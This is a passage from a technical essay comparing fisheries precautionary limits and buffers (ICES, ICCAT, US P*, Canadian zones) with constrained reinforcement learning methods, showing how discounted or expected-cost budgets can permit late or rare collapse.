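Members agreed on new wording in 2019, reproduced in the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol to amend the International Convention for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas* (2023). It would require the commission to apply the precautionary approach and to keep stocks "at or above" the levels that can produce MSY. The MSY biomass would then be a minimum, whereas the old convention allowed it to be treated as a midpoint.

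Three-quarters of the parties must accept the protocol before it takes effect. According to an ICCAT list whose latest entry is from December 2025, seven have done so, and three new members count as having accepted it. A meeting document from ICCAT (2025) describes the protocol as "yet to enter into force". ICCAT reports that it has adopted management procedures for North Atlantic albacore and Atlantic bluefin without waiting for the new wording.

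Winker and colleagues now want ICES to treat the MSY rate as an upper limit too. They argue that fishing somewhat below this rate reduces yield only slightly, while fishing at or above it makes the stock considerably more likely to fall below its limit.

### Where to put the limit

A biomass limit should mark the point where serious harm begins, which for fish usually means impaired recruitment. Recruitment is the number of young fish that join the stock each year. Scientists plot it against the biomass of spawning adults and look for a bend below which recruitment falls as biomass falls. Above the bend, recruitment does not depend much on biomass. ICES calls the biomass at the bend $B_{lim}$.

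Many stocks show no clear bend, and ICES then often uses the lowest biomass on record as the limit. Scientists expect fewer young fish below a bend, but they do not know what will happen below the lowest biomass on record. ICES's *Working Group on Precautionary Approach Terminology* (2001) pointed out that both kinds of limit have the same name. The distinction would also matter for a learning agent, since a boundary around states known to be harmful requires different evidence from a boundary around states that nobody has observed.

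Other managers avoid the search for a bend by taking a fixed share of the unfished biomass or of the biomass that supports MSY. Albertsen, Bartolino and colleagues (2022), in *Workshop on ICES Reference Points (WKREF1)*, compared these conventions. Applied to the example stock, where the unfished biomass is 100 thousand tonnes and the MSY biomass is 50, they give quite different answers:

| Manager | Basis of the limit | Limit for the example stock |
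|---|---|---|
| United States | Usually half the MSY biomass | 25 |
| New Zealand, "soft" limit | Half the MSY biomass or a fifth of the unfished biomass, whichever is higher | 25 |
| Canada, and ICCAT in most cases | 40% of the MSY biomass | 20 |
| Western and Central Pacific tuna commission | A fifth of the unfished biomass | 20 |
| Eastern Pacific tuna commission | Biomass at which recruitment has halved | About 7 |

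Managers respond to these limits differently. For example, a stock that falls below the American or New Zealand limit triggers a rebuilding plan, and New Zealand also has a lower "hard" limit at which it considers closing the fishery. Even so, a stock of 15 thousand tonnes would count as seriously depleted under four of these rules and well above the limit under the fifth.

The ICES limits vary even more. Across 69 stocks, Albertsen and colleagues found values of $B_{lim}$ from 1.3 to 38 per cent of the estimated unfished biomass, with half below 10 per cent. Some of this spread must reflect biology, because species differ in how well they breed at low numbers. But the review found that scientists had also classified stocks with similar data in different ways.

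A fixed share is easier to apply consistently, but it does not show where recovery fails. In the earlier depensation example, the stock could not recover from below a threshold of 20. Growth peaks at a biomass of about 71, and Canada's rule would set the limit at 40 per cent of that, or about 28, well above the threshold. If the threshold were 30, the peak would move only to about 73 and the limit to about 29, so a falling stock would lose the ability to recover before it reached the limit.

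### Computing the buffer

Suppose a manager acts only when the estimated stock reaches $B_{lim}$. The estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, so by then there is an even chance that the true stock is already below the limit. Action has to start earlier, at a higher biomass that ICES calls $B_{pa}$, for "precautionary approach":

$$B_{pa} = B_{lim} \times \exp(1.645\,\sigma)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard error of the logarithm of the latest biomass estimate. When $\sigma$ is small, it is close to the typical percentage error, so $\sigma = 0.2$ means the estimate is usually within about 20 per cent of the true biomass.

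The formula follows from assuming that errors are proportional to the stock and that their logarithms have a bell-shaped distribution. If $\hat{B}$ is the estimate, the probability that the true biomass lies below the limit is

$$P(B < B_{lim}) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(\hat{B}/B_{lim})}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a given value. That chance is 95 per cent at 1.645. Setting the fraction in brackets equal to 1.645 and solving for $\hat{B}$ gives $B_{pa}$. A stock estimated at $B_{pa}$ therefore has a 5 per cent chance of really being below the limit. Magnusson, who documented the formula for a software package, describes it as a way to check whether managers can be at least 95 per cent sure that the stock is above $B_{lim}$.

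With a limit of 20 thousand tonnes, the manager should act when the stock falls to 27.8 thousand tonnes if $\sigma = 0.2$, and at 32.8 thousand if $\sigma = 0.3$. The greater uncertainty raises the threshold for action by 5 thousand tonnes, which is consistent with the UN agreement, which requires more caution when information is uncertain.

In practice, ICES often uses a standard multiplier instead. For Icelandic haddock, ICES's *Workshop on the assessment and management plan evaluation for Icelandic haddock* (2025) set $B_{lim}$ at 46.0 thousand tonnes, the average spawning biomass in 1985 and 2000. This was the lowest level at which the stock had still produced large numbers of young. The workshop multiplied this limit by 1.4 to get a $B_{pa}$ of 64.5 thousand tonnes, allowing for rounding. It used the same multiplier for Icelandic saithe, where a limit of 48 thousand tonnes gave a $B_{pa}$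 of 67 thousand tonnes.

A multiplier of 1.4 corresponds to a $\sigma$ of about 0.2. That may be a fair value for both stocks, but a constant multiplier does not change with the uncertainty in each stock's assessment. If the haddock surveys deteriorated and the true $\sigma$ rose to 0.3, the formula would give a $B_{pa}$ of 75 thousand tonnes, while the multiplier would leave it at 64.5. An engineer who copied the conventional 1.4 into an agent's constraint would likewise get a buffer that does not grow with uncertainty.

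### The American and Canadian versions

The United States applies its buffer to the catch. Scientists multiply the highest allowable fishing rate, usually the MSY rate or a substitute, by the current size of the stock. The result is the overfishing limit, the catch above which overfishing occurs. They then set a lower figure, the acceptable biological catch, to allow for scientific uncertainty. The regional council's annual catch limit may not exceed the acceptable biological catch.

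For stocks with good data, the size of the gap comes from the P* method (pronounced "P-star"). P* is the probability of overfishing that the council is willing to accept, and it has to be below 50 per cent. Suppose the example stock stands at 50 thousand tonnes, so that the overfishing limit is $0.2 \times 50 = 10$ thousand tonnes, and suppose $\sigma$ for that figure is 0.3. If the council accepts a 40 per cent chance of overfishing, the bell curve gives a multiplier of 0.253 in place of 1.645:

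$$10 \times \exp(-0.253 \times 0.3) = 9.3$$

The acceptable biological catch is 9.3 thousand tonnes. It would be 9.6 thousand tonnes at a P* of 45 per cent and 6.1 thousand tonnes at 5 per cent.

The choice of P* also determines how much uncertainty reduces the catch. If $\sigma$ doubles to 0.6, a council with a P* of 45 per cent cuts the catch only from 9.6 to 9.3, while one with a P* of 5 per cent cuts it from 6.1 to 3.7. With a P* of 50 per cent, there would be no buffer at any value of $\sigma$.

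The 40 per cent figure is the risk of overfishing in a given year, whereas the 5 per cent that ICES uses is the risk of the stock being below $B_{lim}$. One year of slight overfishing does little damage to a healthy stock, as the flat top of the yield curve shows, but a stock below $B_{lim}$ may produce few young for years. Accepting a higher risk of overfishing is therefore consistent with ICCAT's principle that the probability should depend on the severity of the harm, provided that the overfishing lasts only a single year. A persistent error in the assessment would cause overfishing for several years in a row.

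Canada divides the range of stock sizes into three zones. Its default boundaries, for stocks without a rule of their own, are shares of the MSY biomass:

| Zone | Share of the MSY biomass | Example stock, thousand tonnes | Fishing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 40% or less | 20 or less | Zero |
| Cautious | Between 40% and 80% | 20 to 40 | Lower the closer the stock is to the limit |
| Healthy | Above 80% | Above 40 | Up to the MSY rate |

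The lower boundary is the limit, which scientists set through peer review at the level below which the stock is suffering serious harm. The cautious zone above it is the buffer, and by default its upper edge is twice the limit. The ICES formula would put the edge in the same place at $\sigma = 0.42$, so Canada's default leaves room for about twice the estimation error that the multiplier of 1.4 allows for. Neither the default nor the multiplier changes with the quality of the surveys.

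### What σ leaves out

A standard error describes how far off an estimate might be if its model is correct. It reflects noisy surveys and uncertain parameters. Winker and colleagues list other sources of error in fisheries, including the wrong choice of model, imperfect enforcement and changes in the ecosystem.

Northern cod shows how large a model error can be. Myers and Cadigan's estimate of the number of cod in 1992 was 1.63 times as high before they allowed for correlated survey errors as it was afterwards. An error of the same proportion in spawning biomass would have exceeded a 1.4 buffer. A model that treats correlated errors as independent also underestimates $\sigma$, so the same mistake can inflate the estimate and shrink the buffer.

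The formula also treats the limit as exact. When ICES updated its assessment of Icelandic haddock in 2025, $B_{lim}$ rose from 35.5 to 46.0 thousand tonnes. That increase would have used up nearly three-quarters of the buffer set by multiplying the old limit by 1.4. In the earlier example, $B_{lim} = 20$, $\sigma = 0.2$ and managers act at 27.8. If the limit itself has an independent error of 0.4 on the same scale, the combined error is $\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.45$. The chance that a stock estimated at 27.8 is below the true limit then rises from 5 to 23 per cent. To bring it back to 5 per cent, managers would have to act at 42.

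Reference points also go out of date. ICES's *Introduction to the advice on fishing opportunities* (2022) treats its MSY reference points as generally valid for up to five to ten years, because prey, predators and the climate all change. The $\sigma$ for the stock also does not account for whether boats keep to their quotas. Canada's cod fleet fished at several times the target rate, and a more precise biomass estimate would not have captured that.

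One remedy is to run several models with different assumptions and see how far their results differ. ICCAT's 2010 group advised scientists to state how much weight they gave each model and, where the hypotheses were too different to average, to give managers a separate table of probabilities for each. This captures more of the uncertainty than a single model does, but not all of it, because it covers only disagreement among the models that someone thought to build.

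Estimates of a user's interest would have the same weakness. With millions of visits to learn from, a platform could fit Saig and Rosenfeld's equation very precisely and obtain a tiny $\sigma$. A tiny $\sigma$ would not show that interest regrows along a logistic curve, and if interest regrows differently, a buffer based on that $\sigma$ would be far too narrow.

### Who chooses the risk

A sceptic could say that buffers settle nothing. People used to argue about how many fish to catch, and now they argue about what risk to accept, with the same interests on each side. The arithmetic gives this objection some support. For a limit of 20 thousand tonnes, the point at which managers have to act depends heavily on the risk they choose:

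| Accepted chance of being below the limit | Act at, if σ = 0.2 | Act at, if σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.8 | 40.2 |
| 5% | 27.8 | 32.8 |
| 10% | 25.8 | 29.4 |
| 20% | 23.7 | 25.7 |
| 50% | 20.0 | 20.0 |

Fish biology does not determine which of these rows to use. In the late 1990s, an ICES study group first proposed a multiplier of 2 in the formula for fishing rates (a risk of about 2.3 per cent), then replaced it with 1.645 (5 per cent) at its next meeting. In the example, with $\sigma = 0.3$, this change would have raised the permitted fishing rate from 0.22 to 0.24 without any new information about the stock.

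Someone does have to make a value judgement, as the objection says, but it helps to make it openly and keep it separate from the science. ICCAT's Dublin group proposed that scientists should calculate reference points and probabilities without any "hidden" factors that made them more or less cautious, and that managers should choose the acceptable risk. A minister who wants a bigger quota then has to defend a higher chance of depleting the stock, instead of picking the most optimistic estimate in the range and presenting that choice as scientific.

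Managers can also set the acceptable risk before they know how much catch they will have to give up in a particular year. New Zealand's standard for testing harvest strategies specifies at least a 50 per cent chance of reaching the biomass target, at most a 10 per cent chance of breaching the soft limit and at most a 2 per cent chance of breaching the hard limit. Once such numbers are in force, disagreement among scientists no longer helps those who want to fish more. If it increases $\sigma$, it widens the buffer and lowers the catch, which gives the industry a reason to pay for better surveys. In the example, at 5 per cent risk, reducing $\sigma$ from 0.3 to 0.2 would lower the stock size at which boats must start fishing below the full rate from 32.8 to 27.8 thousand tonnes.

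This reply depends on $\sigma$ being estimated honestly. Anyone who loses the argument over the risk level can still shrink the buffer by claiming that the estimates are more precise than they are. If $\sigma$ is understated by half, a 5 per cent rule is really a 20 per cent rule. The division of labour at ICCAT offers some protection, because the people who estimate the error are not supposed to set the quota. A company that trains an agent on user engagement would have to create that separation deliberately. If one team estimates users' interest, reports its own margin of error and picks the acceptable risk, it can loosen the limit at any of the three steps.

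## What a constrained Markov decision process does and does not forbid

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) can represent a stock limit as a small budget for a cost that the learning agent incurs whenever the stock is below the limit. A policy can stay within such a budget and still be certain to destroy the stock.

### The definition

The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, state the problem in a form that, slightly simplified, reads:

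$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t C_t\right] \le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $R_t$ and $C_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $d$ is the budget. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the ways a run could turn out under that policy. The designer writes the cost function, chooses $d$, and can add more costs, each with its own budget.

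For a fishery, let the cost be 1 in any year when the stock is below its limit and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a stock that is always below the limit has a total discounted cost of 10. Multiplying the total by $1 - \gamma$ gives a weighted share of years below the limit, from 0 to 1, in which each year counts a tenth less than the year before. A budget of 5 per cent on this scale is $d = 0.5$ in the original units.

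When there are finitely many states and actions and the designer knows how each action changes the state, linear programming finds an optimal policy. That policy may have to be random (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*), whereas an unconstrained problem always has an optimal policy without randomness.

Suppose a manager has two policies. The bold one catches 10 thousand tonnes a year on average but leaves the stock below its limit 20 per cent of the time. The cautious one catches 9 thousand tonnes and never leaves the stock below its limit. If the budget allows the stock to be below the limit for an expected 5 per cent of the time, the best plan is to choose a policy at random at the start, with a one-quarter probability of choosing the bold one, and follow it throughout. The expected time below the limit is then exactly 5 per cent, and the expected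 catch is 9.25 thousand tonnes a year. But if the bold policy is chosen, the stock is still below its limit 20 per cent of the time. The plan meets the budget only because the expectation also includes the cases where the cautious policy is chosen.

### A price on cost

Most learning problems are too large for linear programming. The usual alternative is the Lagrangian method, which folds the constraint into the reward:

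$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier $\lambda$ as a "learned price of constraint violation". The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first improves the policy at the current price, treating each unit of cost as a loss of $\lambda$ units of reward. Then it measures the cost and adjusts the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\}$$

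The price rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under, at a speed set by $\alpha$.

In the example with two policies, the bold one is worth $10 - 0.2\lambda$ and the cautious one 9, so the agent prefers the bold one as long as $\lambda$ is below 5. Let $\alpha$ be 8 and let $\lambda$ start at zero. The bold policy is 15 percentage points over budget, so each update under it raises $\lambda$ by 1.2. The agent chooses the bold policy five times in a row, at values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 4.8, with a cost four times the budget. When $\lambda$ reaches 6.0, the agent switches to the cautious policy, which lowers $\lambda$ by 0.4 per update. Three updates later $\lambda$ is back at 4.8 and the agent chooses the bold policy again. From then on it repeats a cycle of one bold policy and three cautious ones.

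The cost averaged over a cycle is 5 per cent, exactly the budget, although neither policy has that cost. An engineer who stops training at a random moment and deploys the latest policy has a one in four chance of deploying the bold policy.

Real algorithms change the policy gradually, but they oscillate too. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses control engineering to explain why. The Lagrange multiplier, or penalty weight, is a running sum of past violations, so it reacts late when the policy changes and then overshoots. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reduced the swings by making the multiplier also depend on the current violation and on how fast it is changing. Zhang and colleagues add a running estimate of the disturbances that affect the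 constraint cost. In their benchmark tests, this reduced the frequency of violations by up to 74 per cent, their size by up to 89 per cent and the average cost by up to 67 per cent.

Their method includes a temporary budget that starts at the untrained policy's cost and tightens smoothly towards $d$. That makes sense in a simulator, where early violations harm nobody. The United Nations agreement on fish stocks prescribes the opposite order for new fisheries. States start with cautious catch limits and keep them until they have enough data to judge the effect of fishing. The treaty's order is safer for a stock that may not recover.

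The theory has had the same weakness as the practice. Lu and colleagues note that the usual guarantees cover a random mixture of all the policies produced in training, and that "any single policy may significantly violate the constraints". Their algorithm has a guarantee for the final policy. The computation it needs grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about 11 times as much computation. An earlier method with a comparable guarantee, limited to problems with a fixed end date, needed about 1,000 times as much. The new guarantee still does not cover the policies the agent tries during training.

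Some ways of adding up violations can hide the oscillation. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes soft violation, in which amounts below the limit cancel amounts above it, from hard violation, which counts only the amounts above it. In the two-policy example, both totals are 0.6 after the first four updates. After 400 more, the soft total is still 0.6, but the hard total is 15.6.

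The labels are not standard, either. *Replicable Constrained Bandits* (Bollini, Genalti and colleagues, 2026) counts only over-spending in its "soft constraints" setting. It reserves "hard" for algorithms that meet the constraint in every round, and these must be given a safe strategy before they start.

### Smaller steps

Achiam and colleagues tried to keep every policy within budget during training, and not just the last one. Their method, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), repeats the following steps:

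1. Run the current policy and record its rewards and costs.
2. Estimate from these data how small changes to the policy would affect both.
3. Pick the change that promises the most reward, provided that the predicted cost is within budget and the new policy behaves much like the old one.
4. Shrink the change if the estimates suggest that it breaks the constraint after all.
5. If no permitted change would bring the cost within budget, ignore reward and take the step that reduces cost fastest.

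The third step keeps the policy inside a "trust region", where data from the old policy still predict how the new one will perform. CPO recalculates the penalty weight on cost at each update, so it doesn't rely on a running sum that can lag.

Its guarantee is looser than it sounds. The new policy's cost can exceed the budget by up to

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the trust region and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest change in expected cost that the new policy's choice of action makes in any one state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_C = 0.1$, the excess could reach 1.27 on a budget of 0.5. In normalised terms, a 5 per cent budget could become nearly 18 per cent.

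CPO did much better than this worst case in experiments. Achiam and colleagues rewarded simulated robots for running in a wide circle and assigned a cost for leaving a narrower safe area. CPO kept the cost close to the limit. The Lagrangian method usually ended within the limit but exceeded it during training. With a four-legged robot, it roughly met the constraint until about the 350th update, when the robot learned to run and its cost rose faster than the method could raise the penalty weight. A weight fitted to an agent's old abilities can be too low for its new ones. Fixed weights did even worse. With a weight of 1, the robot incurred enormous costs, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

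Achiam and colleagues also built in a margin by adding to the cost a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon. The robot therefore began to incur cost before it reached the boundary. The margin almost cancelled the method's approximation errors.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* has a margin closer to the fisheries buffer. It proves that a policy which starts out safe will, with high probability, never exceed its constraint by more than a margin that depends on the bias of the estimates and the number of trial runs. Tightening the constraint by this margin makes the original constraint hold exactly. More data shrink the margin, as better surveys shrink the buffer around a biomass limit. In simulations of a squatting humanoid robot whose body had to stay above a minimum height, the method was safer than CPO and earned more reward. It was also safer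 than a Lagrangian method that earned about the same reward. But the experiments did not satisfy all the theorem's assumptions, including the required number of trial runs, so they do not test the margin.

### A budget that a collapsed fishery can meet

Suppose that training has worked perfectly and the final policy is within budget. Take the fishery cost from before, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a normalised budget of 5 per cent. Now consider a policy that keeps the stock healthy for years 0 to 28 and destroys it for good in year 29. Its normalised cost is

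$$(1 - 0.9)\sum_{t=29}^{\infty} 0.9^t = 0.9^{29} = 0.047$$

The policy satisfies the constraint even though it is certain to destroy the stock permanently. If it had destroyed the stock one year earlier, the constrained quantity would have been 0.052, which exceeds the limit.

A higher discount factor only delays the point at which the constraint permits certain destruction. At 0.95 the constraint permits it from year 59, and at 0.99 from step 299. An agent that makes one decision a day, as a recommender system might, reaches step 299 in less than a year.

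The constraint permits this policy, but whether an agent would choose it depends on the reward. Clark's argument about discounting implies that an agent has a reason to liquidate any stock that grows more slowly than the discount rate, if the last fish are still worth catching. For such a stock, the budget would do little more than delay the collapse.

An expectation also averages over runs. If a policy destroys the stock immediately in one run out of 20 and never harms it in the other 19, its normalised cost is 5 per cent. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its constraint applies to the expected cost and does not guarantee that every run stays within budget. Its safety theorem holds "with high probability", but this is the probability that the average cost is within budget, not the proportion of runs that are safe.

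Benchmarks also use the average. In *CRAX* (2026), a policy counts as safe if its cost per episode, averaged over 128 test episodes, is below 25. If each episode had 1,000 steps and each unsafe step had a cost of 1, a policy that was unsafe at every step of three episodes and at no step of the other 125 would have an average cost of 23.4 and count as safe.

### Three meanings of a 5 per cent risk

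Fisheries scientists have had a similar problem with their own rule. ICES calls a management plan precautionary if the probability of the spawning stock being below its limit, $B_{lim}$, is at most 5 per cent. Bertignac, Bjornsson and colleagues (2019), in *Workshop on Guidelines for Management Strategy Evaluations (WKGMSE2)*, list three ways in which ICES scientists had interpreted this probability:

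- the average of the yearly probabilities over a period
- the probability in the worst single year
- the probability of being below the limit at least once in the period.

If the risk is 5 per cent every year and the years are independent, the first two are 5 per cent. Over 20 years, the third is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64 per cent.

ICES now judges a management plan by its risk in the worst year. In the workshop's example, a simulated stock has a 2 per cent risk in its first year, 7 per cent in the second, 22 per cent in the third and fourth, 7 per cent in the fifth and almost none after that. Over 20 years the average risk is 3 per cent, the worst year's is 22 per cent, and the chance of at least one breach is 42 per cent. The plan would meet a 5 per cent limit on average risk, but it fails ICES's test because the same limit applies to the worst year. It would also satisfy a CMDP constraint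 set at 5 per cent, because with $\gamma = 0.9$ the normalised expected cost of those yearly risks is 4.9 per cent.

The table compares the measures over 40 years for three simple policies, all of which meet the 5 per cent discounted budget.

| Policy | Discounted cost | Average year | Worst year | At least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent 5% risk each year | 5% | 5% | 5% | 87% |
| Permanent collapse at the start in 1 run of 20 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
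| Certain collapse from year 29 | 4.7% | 27.5% | 100% | 100% |

The first policy looks far worse than the second in the last column, but its dips may last only a year, while the second policy's collapses are permanent. Bertignac and colleagues similarly point out that the chance of at least one breach does not measure how long a stock takes to recover, and that long-lived species usually take longer.

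When recovery is impossible, the worst-year and at-least-once measures are equal, because every run that has collapsed is still below the limit in the final year. Keeping either one under 5 per cent over 20 years then requires a yearly risk of collapse of no more than about 0.26 per cent. A designer worried about irreversible harm can therefore use ICES's worst-year test, as long as the simulation covers the whole period of concern, since a 20-year simulation would miss a collapse in year 29.

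Other bodies measure the risk differently. ICCAT uses the proportion of years in which biomass is above the limit, which is an average. EU rules contain two different 5 per cent probabilities, and Stockholm University's *ICES headline advice does not suffice for sustainable fisheries (part 1)* warns against confusing them.

ICES makes two exceptions to its rule that a stock must have at least a 95 per cent chance of being above the limit. A stock that is already below the limit cannot meet the rule this year, so a recovery plan has to reach that probability by a year named in advance. The second exception is for some short-lived species, which would have more than a 5 per cent chance of falling below the limit through natural variation even if nobody fished, so a CMDP with this constraint would have no feasible policy.

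Estimating a small probability also takes many simulations. By the workshop's calculation, if the true risk is 5 per cent, 500 runs will usually give an estimate between 3 and 7 per cent. For the 128 episodes that CRAX uses, the same formula gives a range of about 1 to 9 per cent. The worst-year figure is even harder to estimate, because taking the highest of several noisy estimates tends to overstate it.

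Running more simulations cannot correct a wrong model. The workshop concluded that nobody can establish scientifically whether the absolute risk is above or below 5 per cent, because the result depends on which uncertainties the modellers included. It also concluded that such simulations are better at ranking strategies than at estimating absolute risk. An agent's measured risk depends on its simulator in the same way.

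### Targets and limits as constraints

Annex II's rule that a fishery may not exceed its target on average resembles an expectation constraint, but the annex does not mention discounting. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the first ten years carry 65 per cent of the total weight, so an agent could fish lightly for ten years, heavily from then on, and still meet the target on a discounted average. Even a constraint that represents a target should therefore use an undiscounted average.

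The risk of breaching a limit must be "very low", so a limit requires a chance constraint or a state-wise constraint, which the agent has to satisfy at every step. A CMDP with a small enough budget can have the same effect as a chance constraint. Suppose the chance of any breach in 30 years must be at most 5 per cent. Without discounting, keeping the expected number of years with a breach below 0.05 is enough, because the chance of at least one such year cannot be higher than the expected number. That is a budget of 0.17 per cent of years, one-thirtieth of the 5 per cent a designer might have entered.

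Discounting also weakens this guarantee, and *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives a formula for how much. With $\gamma = 0.9$ over 30 years, the guaranteed ceiling on the risk of a breach rises from 5 to 34 per cent, because discounting gives a breach in the last year very little weight. Restoring the 5 per cent guarantee means cutting the budget again, to about 0.025 per cent. A budget that small is sufficient but not necessary, so the agent may be much more cautious than the chance constraint requires.

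The same work covers chance constraints directly, but its experiments used the cumulative version. Training on the chance constraint tended to stall, possibly because the feedback showed only whether a whole run had been safe. The cost in the experiments also changed as the robot neared the edge of the safe set, which gave it earlier feedback.

### Constraints that come closer to a limit

The CMDP budget has two loopholes, late collapse and rare collapse, which need different fixes. The table applies several 5 per cent constraints to policies that exploit these loopholes.

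| Constraint | Certain collapse in year 29 | Immediate collapse in 1 run of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected discounted cost | Passes | Passes |
| Long-run average cost | Fails | Passes |
| Average discounted cost in the worst tenth of runs | Passes | Fails |
| At most 2 bad years in 40, in every run | Fails | Fails |
| Never below the limit | Fails | Fails |

**Average-reward CMDPs** drop the discount factor and constrain the long-run average cost per step. A stock that stays collapsed for ever has an average cost of 1, no matter when it collapses. But temporary harm, even 50 years below the limit, adds nothing to an infinite average. The average can also be taken across different outcomes. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) allows policies that make one random draw at the start and follow the result for ever, like the choice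 between the bold and cautious policies.

Wei and colleagues also calculate how much data it takes to meet such a constraint exactly, rather than to within a small error. Their algorithm does this by aiming for a slightly stricter constraint, and the number of samples grows by a factor of about $1/\zeta^2$, where $\zeta$ is the margin by which the safest available policy can beat the requirement. If the requirement is 95 per cent of years above the limit and the safest policy achieves 96 per cent, $\zeta$ is 0.01 and the factor is about 10,000. They prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence. Stocks that vary a lot even without fishing leave the smallest margins, so an agent would need the most data to manage them.

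**Conditional value at risk**, or CVaR, is the average cost in the worst share of runs, such as the worst tenth. *TRC* (2023) combines it with trust-region updates like those of CPO. If one run in 20 collapses immediately, half of the worst tenth are total losses, so their average cost is 50 per cent and the policy fails the constraint. But a policy that is certain to collapse in year 29 has a discounted cost of 4.7 per cent in every run, so its CVaR is also 4.7 per cent. CVaR rules out such a policy only if the cost is undiscounted.

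**Budgets carried in the state** give each run its own allowance and let the agent see how much is left. A run with low costs can then no longer offset one with high costs. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for running power grids, includes one such method, Sauté PPO. Its version discounts the costs it subtracts from the budget, so a collapse in year 29 would use up only 0.47 of a budget of 0.5. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds up costs without discounting and uses the remaining budget to cap the cost of each action.

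A stock that falls below its limit takes time to recover, so an agent can commit itself to more cost than its remaining budget allows. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) calculates in advance, for each state and remaining budget, whether the agent can still finish safely, and rules out actions that would make this impossible. The example stock from earlier sections has a growth rate of 0.4, a carrying capacity of 100 thousand tonnes and a limit of 20. Without fishing, it needs one year to return to the limit from 14.4 and three years from 7. An agent whose budget allows only one more year below the limit must therefore keep the stock above 14.4. If 20 is also the minimum viable size, a stock below it will not recover, so no budget is large enough.

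**Reachability constraints** apply the same reasoning with a budget of zero. They require that the agent can stay on the right side of the limit from now on if it makes the best possible choices. In an earlier example, Canada's default rule set the limit at about 29 thousand tonnes for a stock that could not recover from below 30 thousand. A stock of 29.5 thousand tonnes passes a check on its current state, but it will fall below the limit even if all fishing stops. A reachability constraint would set the boundary at 30 thousand tonnes instead. The designer or the agent has to know the stock's dynamics well enough to find that number. Barrier functions, a related tool, restrict individual actions in much the same way as a harvest control rule.

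*Safe Score Matching* (2026) trains agents under a constraint of this kind. Other methods learn a separate penalty weight (a Lagrange multiplier) for every state, as *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes. The multiplier converges in states from which the agent can stay safe and keeps growing in states from which it cannot. These multipliers oscillate even more than a single multiplier does. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls stable training an open challenge, proposes a method to achieve it, and proves that any policy the method converges to is feasible and optimal.

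Safe Score Matching assumes that an action always has the same result in the same state. Fish stocks are less predictable. A run of cold years can push almost any stock below its limit, so requiring certainty would rule out every policy. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead require the agent to reach a goal while avoiding unsafe states with a probability of at least $p$, at the lowest expected cost. In simulated robot tasks, their method met this requirement more often than earlier ones and at lower cost. Rebuilding a depleted stock could be framed the same way, with the limit as the goal and the point of no return as the state to avoid.

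## Rules that cut the take before the limit is reached

To decide how much a fleet may catch this year, fisheries managers need a harvest control rule as well as a limit on stock size. The rule turns each new estimate of the stock into a permitted catch and starts cutting the catch while the stock is still above its limit. Engineers who work on safe control have a related tool, the control barrier function, which caps how fast a system may approach the edge of its safe region. For the same stock and limit, the two tools allow very different catches.

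### The sloped rule

A standard harvest control rule sets the harvest rate $U$, the share of the stock that the fleet may take, from the estimated biomass $\hat{B}$:

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \hat{B} < X_1 \\ U_{max}\,\dfrac{\hat{B} - X_1}{X_2 - X_1} & X_1 \le \hat{B} \le X_2 \\ U_{max} & \hat{B} > X_2 \end{cases}$$

Managers usually put $X_1$ at the limit and $X_2$ at the top of the buffer. In reinforcement learning terms, the rule is a policy with three parameters.

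Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *A fishery decision-making framework incorporating the precautionary approach* sets a default rule of this shape. For the example stock ($K = 100$, $r = 0.4$), it gives $X_1 = 20$, $X_2 = 40$ and a top rate of 0.2. At a stock of 40, the fleet may take 8 thousand tonnes. At 30, the rate halves to 0.1 and the permitted catch falls to 3 thousand tonnes. The catch falls by more than 60 per cent when the stock falls by a quarter, because the fleet takes a smaller share of fewer fish.

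The Canadian policy requires the cuts to start far enough above the limit that managers can notice a decline and their measures can work. The slope need not be a straight line, as long as removals keep falling with the stock. Managers must also prepare a rebuilding plan before the stock reaches the limit, in some cases as soon as it is halfway down the slope.

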